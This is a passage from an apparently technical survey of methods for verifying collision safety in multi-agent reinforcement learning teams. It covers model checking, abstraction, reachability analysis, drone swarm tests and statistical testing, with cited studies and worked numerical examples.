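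A proof about a trained team applies only to that team, whereas a shield's proof covers any policy that runs under it. But a verified team needs no extra component during operation. In the studies below, proofs about the trained networks themselves are limited to small games, while proofs for more complex teams replace the networks or their surroundings with simpler substitutes.

### Model checking

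Fixing all the policies turns a Markov game into a Markov chain, in which each state leads to the next with fixed probabilities:

$$P_\pi(s' \mid s) = \sum_{a} \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(a_i \mid s)\Big)\, P(s' \mid s, a)$$

A model checker is a program that calculates exact probabilities in such a chain. Engineers usually write the requirement in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), where "the probability of ever colliding is at most 1%" is written $P_{\le 0.01}[\Diamond\, \textit{collision}]$.

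Suppose blue is in cell 3 of the corridor and orange in cell 5. In each round, each robot enters cell 4 with probability 0.1 and otherwise waits, and the run ends once a robot has entered. Both enter with probability 0.01 and both wait with probability 0.81, after which they face the same situation again. The collision probability p of the whole run therefore satisfies

$$p = 0.01 + 0.81\,p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \tfrac{1}{19} \approx 0.053$$

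Each round has a 1% chance of ending in a collision, but a whole run has a 5.3% chance, so the team fails a 1% limit on whole runs. Two possible runs are enough for a counterexample. The robots collide in round one of the first run, which has probability 0.01, and in round two of the second, which has probability 0.0081. Together these runs have probability 0.0181, which exceeds the limit of 0.01.

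If the engineer fixes only some of the policies, the model is still a game, and the engineer has to check whether the fixed agents stay safe whatever the others do. PRISM-games, an extension of the model checker PRISM, analyses stochastic games with several players. In the corridor, blue alone can't guarantee safety against everything orange might do, so the engineer has to assume something about orange's behaviour or fix orange's policy too.

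The main obstacle is the number of states. A team of ten agents, each with 100 local states, has 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ joint states. A program that examined a billion of them per second would need about 3,200 years.

A trained team usually visits only a small part of this space. *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) uses this for games in which agents take turns. The program begins at the starting state, gets an action from the network whose turn it is, adds only the states to which that action can lead, and repeats this for each new state. In the last stage of a simulated Pokémon battle, the full model had about 31.5 million states and exceeded the computer's memory. Two trained networks, each with four layers of 256 neurons, could reach only 6,720 of those states, and checking them took 401 seconds. For a complete battle, even this method reached its time limit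 of 24 hours.

In another of Gross's tests, three agents collected coins on a 4 × 4 grid. The chain had 199 states, and the model checker took 47 seconds to compute a 36% probability of a collision. The largest team had 100 agents in a simple gambling game, but its chain had only 100 states. For verification, the number of states the agents can reach matters more than the number of agents.

Gross models a random policy as if it always took its most likely action, which can hide accidents. If two drivers at the crossing each go with probability 0.49, both wait forever in the model, but the real drivers collide in 24% of attempts. The result is valid only if the deployed agents also always take their most likely action.

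### Checking a simpler model

When even the reachable part is too large, an engineer can check a smaller model and try to show that the result carries over. El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León (2021), in *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors*, did this for three agents that collect six flags in rooms watched by cameras. The full game has about 820 million states, compared with about 15,000 for a single agent. Their method has three stages:

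1. A program groups states into abstract states and replaces single actions with longer ones, such as going to another room.
2. It generates joint policies for the abstract game, and the model checker Storm tests each against the requirements.
3. The agents learn detailed policies with independent deep Q-learning, while a shield blocks any action that doesn't fit the chosen abstract policy.

The grouping must be a bisimulation. Roughly, any move from one state in a group must have a counterpart from every other state in that group, though the counterpart may take several steps. El Mqirmi and colleagues prove that the abstract and full games then satisfy the same requirements in a restricted form of PCTL. This form can express "the agent is never caught" but not "the agent is not caught within ten steps", because the same behavior can take a different number of steps in the two games.

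Of 1,000 abstract joint policies, only one met all the requirements. Using the cameras' highest detection rates, Storm calculated capture probabilities of 0, 0.297 and 0.176 for the three agents. Their respective limits were 0.15, 0.3 and 0.3. In tests, the trained agents had average capture rates of 0, 0.118 and 0.052.

El Mqirmi and colleagues switched the shield off for these tests, arguing that the agents had learned to avoid the forbidden actions. The proof covers only agents that follow the abstract policy, which an unshielded network may not do, so the evidence for the final networks comes from testing. The capture limits are also an easier constraint than collision avoidance, because whether a camera catches an agent depends on that agent's own moves.

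Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, simplified the policies instead. They trained teams of up to seven simulated drones to find targets on a 20 × 20 grid while exchanging messages. They then trained a decision tree to imitate each drone's network and translated the trees into a model for PRISM. In the five-drone team, each tree had about 1,800 decision nodes and chose the same action as its network 97.9% of the time.

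PRISM did not check all the drones at once. It analysed each pair separately, in models of about 160,000 states, and represented the other drones by statistics from 1,000 recorded runs. Since every collision involves a pair, adding up the pairs' collision probabilities gives a valid upper limit for the team:

$$P(\text{any collision}) \le \sum_{i<j} P(\text{drones } i \text{ and } j \text{ collide})$$

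For five drones, the sum was 0.3%, below the required 1%, and the analysis took 52 minutes. For seven drones, the sum was 0.41%, and the analysis took 3 hours and 46 minutes.

The sum is only as reliable as the individual probabilities. Farooq and Iqbal estimate that each could be off by up to 0.08 percentage points, or 1.68 points over 21 pairs. Adding this to 0.41% gives a total of up to 2.09%, although they write that it would still be well below 1%.

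The step from trees to networks is even weaker. Over an episode of 200 steps, a tree that disagrees with its network 2.1% of the time makes about four different choices, and one of them could cause a collision. Farooq and Iqbal's formal bound adds 200 × 0.021 = 4.2 to the collision probability, which is uninformative because probabilities can't exceed 1. They therefore ran the original networks for 10,000 episodes and observed collisions in 0.2% of them. This test is better evidence about the networks than the proof about the trees is. Even without the proof, it puts the collision rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, for random starting positions in the simulator.

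### Bounding a network's output

Model checking needs a finite list of states, but a drone's position and speed are continuous. Reachability analysis instead works with whole sets of states, such as every distance between 2 and 3 metres. To do this, it must first bound what a network can output for any input in the set.

A tiny network shows how this works. Orange stands still 2 to 3 m away, and blue must stay at least 1 m from it. Blue's network turns the distance d into an approach speed:

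$$v(d) = 0.5 \max(0,\, d-1) - 0.5 \max(0,\, d-2)$$

For every distance between 2 and 3 m, the speed is exactly 0.5 m/s. Interval arithmetic bounds each part separately. The first maximum lies between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the speed lies between 0 and 1 m/s. This bound is correct but loose, because interval arithmetic combines the highest value of one part with the lowest value of the other, although both depend on the same distance.

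The looseness grows when the program follows the robot over time. With one decision per second, the next distance is d − v(d). The program uses the set of possible distances after one step as the input for the next.

| Method | Distance after 1 s (m) | Distance after 2 s (m) |
|---|---|---|
| True range | 1.50 to 2.50 | 1.25 to 2.00 |
| Interval arithmetic on the whole range | 1.00 to 3.00 | 0.00 to 3.50 |
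| Interval arithmetic on eight equal pieces | 1.44 to 2.56 | 1.09 to 2.19 |

The program can't rule out a collision after two seconds when it uses the whole range at once, but it proves that blue keeps its distance when it splits the range into eight pieces. The robot is safe if the calculated set lies entirely in the safe region. If the set partly overlaps the unsafe region, the program has to split the range further or use a tighter method.

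Splitting the state space becomes impractical with several robots. A drone's position and velocity take six numbers, so ten drones need 60. Even halving each number's range gives 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, pieces.

Tighter methods track how each neuron depends on the input. In the example, both maxima grow at the same rate with distance, so their difference stays constant and such a method finds that the speed is exactly 0.5 m/s. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) report in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that α,β-CROWN, a tool of this kind, scales well on their single-agent benchmarks. But the verification problem is NP-hard in the worst case. Each max(0, x) neuron can be active or inactive, so 100 neurons have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations.

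Some tools list all the inputs for which a network makes an unsafe choice, which helps engineers decide where to retrain it. For one aircraft network, Marzari and colleagues report that an exact list took 6,352 seconds to compute, while an approximate one took 12.8 seconds and covered 90.8% of the unsafe inputs. An approximate list can find faults quickly, but it can't show that none remain.

Most of the tools that they compare examine a single decision. A typical question is whether a robot could choose to move forward when its laser scanner shows an obstacle ahead, allowing for some measurement error. A robot that passes every such check may still crash after a series of individually acceptable decisions, so a safety proof also needs the robot's dynamics. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) writes the combined system as

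$$x_{t+1} = f\big(x_t,\, \pi_\theta(x_t)\big)$$

where f describes the dynamics and $\pi_\theta$ is the network. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), early attempts to carry sets through both parts often had large errors of the kind in the table. The proof also covers only the steps calculated, unless the set at some step lies inside an earlier one, in which case it covers all later steps too.

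Teams are also harder to verify when agents see only part of the environment, because such agents often use networks with memory, whose next action depends on everything they have seen. A verification program that bounds each memory value by a simple range includes combinations of values that no real history could produce, so it may report accidents that can't happen.

The other difficulty is the coupled constraint. Marzari and colleagues define a violation by a cooperative team as a violation by at least one of its agents, so a program could check each agent separately. But separate checks miss collisions caused by two actions that are each safe alone. They suffice if the engineer proves that each network stays within a list of permitted actions, like the lists local shields enforce. Marzari and colleagues leave open when separate checks are enough.

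### Verse and a swarm of real drones

*Verse* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a tool of the same name for reachability analysis with several agents. A user writes each agent's decision rules in Python and supplies a map, a sensor model and a simulator of the agents' motion. On a two-lane road, for example, a rule might make a car change lanes when it detects another car close ahead.

Verse carries a set of states forward in time. If only some of those states would trigger a lane change, it follows both possibilities, so the analysis branches. Sensor noise adds branches, since a rule can fire if any reading within the error range would trigger it. In the road example, a car has three intentions (cruise, switch left or switch right) and four types of track, or 12 combinations. Seven cars have 12⁷ combinations, or about 36 million. Verse expands only those the cars can reach.

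In a later article, also titled *Verse*, Li, Braught and colleagues (2026) verified a scenario with seven agents and 37 modes in 90 seconds on a standard laptop. On multi-agent problems, the tool was about ten times as fast as JuliaReach, another reachability program, but its bounds were looser. Agents in Verse influence each other only when they switch modes, so a trained policy that continuously adjusts its steering to its neighbours doesn't fit directly. Brorholt and colleagues also point out that Verse's results cover a limited period and so don't establish an invariant safe set.

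Reachability analysis can also run during operation, on a much simpler model. Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, tested this outdoors with eight drones, each carrying a small Raspberry Pi computer. Every drone repeatedly calculates a box containing the positions it could reach in the next four seconds and broadcasts it to the others. If another drone's box overlaps its own, the drone takes avoiding action. The swarm had no collisions in six flights.

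Each check took about half a second, and transmitting the boxes took 300 to 500 milliseconds of that. More computing time gives tighter boxes. In one example, the boxes for the same drones overlapped when calculated in 1 millisecond but not when calculated in 50. The boxes are based on each drone's current motion, so a sudden manoeuvre can take a drone out of its box. The method also doesn't examine a learned policy. Tests under real conditions are rare. Phillips and colleagues surveyed 330 papers on swarms and multi-robot systems and found that only 1% included outdoor experiments with more than three drones.

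The table lists the largest or most demanding cases from these studies.

| Study | Agents | What the program checked | Size or horizon | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross | 2 | Trained networks, end of a Pokémon battle | 6,720 states | 401 s |
| Gross | 100 | Trained networks, gambling game | 100 states | 296 s |
| Farooq and Iqbal | 7 | Decision trees, in pairs | 200 steps | 3 h 46 min |
| Li and colleagues | 7 | Decision rules in Python | 37 modes | 90 s |
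| Phillips and colleagues | 8 | Current motion of real drones | next 4 s | about 0.5 s per check |

### Checking only equilibrium behaviour

Rational verification checks a requirement only for behaviour that can occur in a Nash equilibrium. It needs no trained policies, since it derives the agents' behaviour from their goals. That makes it useful for designing rules. An aviation authority, for example, could ask whether competing delivery companies would have any reason to break a proposed right-of-way rule.

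The assumption is doubtful for trained agents. Brorholt and colleagues object that learned agents don't always act optimally, and many learning algorithms aren't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Even a small departure from equilibrium can matter for safety. At the crossing, one equilibrium is for one driver always to go and the other always to wait. Suppose the second driver has learned to go 5% of the time. It loses 1 point each time it goes, so its average return is only 0.05 below the best possible. But the drivers now collide in one attempt out of 20, compared with none at the equilibrium.

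The result also depends on which equilibria the engineer checks. The crossing has both safe and unsafe equilibria, so "some equilibrium is safe" is true and "every equilibrium is safe" is false. Neither result shows whether the two trained drivers are safe.

### What clean test runs show

An engineer who can't prove a requirement can still run the team many times and count violations. If a run has a violation with probability p, the chance of seeing none in N independent runs is

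$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

This falls to 5% when pN is about 3. After N runs without a violation, the engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is at most about 3/N. The driving times below assume runs of 25 seconds, the length Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used.

| Highest acceptable violation rate | Clean runs needed | Driving time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2 hours |
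| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 21 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 2.4 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 2,400 years |

The number of runs needed does not depend on the size of the networks or the number of agents, which is a great advantage over the methods above. The larger numbers are feasible in a fast simulator. At Gigaflow's speed, 3 million runs would take about three and a half minutes and 3 billion about 57 hours, but the result would apply only to the simulator.

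One violation in 3 million runs weakens the result but doesn't make the test useless, since the limit rises only from 1 to about 1.6 per million. For a hard constraint, however, that violation is a counterexample, and no number of runs without a violation can prove that violations never happen.

Test runs must also resemble actual operation. Farooq and Iqbal placed their drones at random and warn that the results may not hold if the drones start close together or near the edge. If the drones start spread out in every test run, more runs won't show how they behave from a crowded start.

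### When a teammate changes

Proofs and test results for a fixed team no longer apply once an engineer retrains or replaces one of its agents. Suppose a company trains two pairs of drivers for the crossing. In pair A, the first driver always goes and the second always waits. In pair B, the first always waits and the second always goes. Each pair completes 3 million runs without a collision. The company then puts the first driver of pair A together with the second driver of pair B. Both always go, so they collide every time.

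The number of runs needed to test every combination grows quickly. Ten agents with two software versions each can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 teams. At 3 million runs per team, testing them all would take about 3 billion runs.

An engineer can also repeat a proof after each change. With the pair models of Farooq and Iqbal, an engineer who replaces one drone in a team of seven strictly has to repeat the calculations for all 21 pairs, not just the six that include the new drone, because each model also contains statistics on how the remaining drones behave, and those drones may react differently to a new teammate.

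A proof remains valid after such changes if it relies only on what each teammate is guaranteed to do. In the platoon of Brorholt and colleagues, the engineer can replace a car's policy as long as the car's shield still prevents it from hitting the car ahead. A reachability proof that covers every action a neighbour could take also holds for a new neighbour with the same physical limits. Such a proof is conservative, however, because it must cover actions that a sensible neighbour would never take.

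Garg and colleagues argue that a verification method should also remain valid when the number of agents or the links between them change. For example, a communication network with fixed links stays connected if each linked pair stays within range, but checking those pairs is not enough when the links can change. Pairwise reachability proofs can extend to a larger team only under assumptions about how sparsely the agents are spread. A warehouse team verified with ten robots may therefore need a new proof when the operator adds an eleventh.
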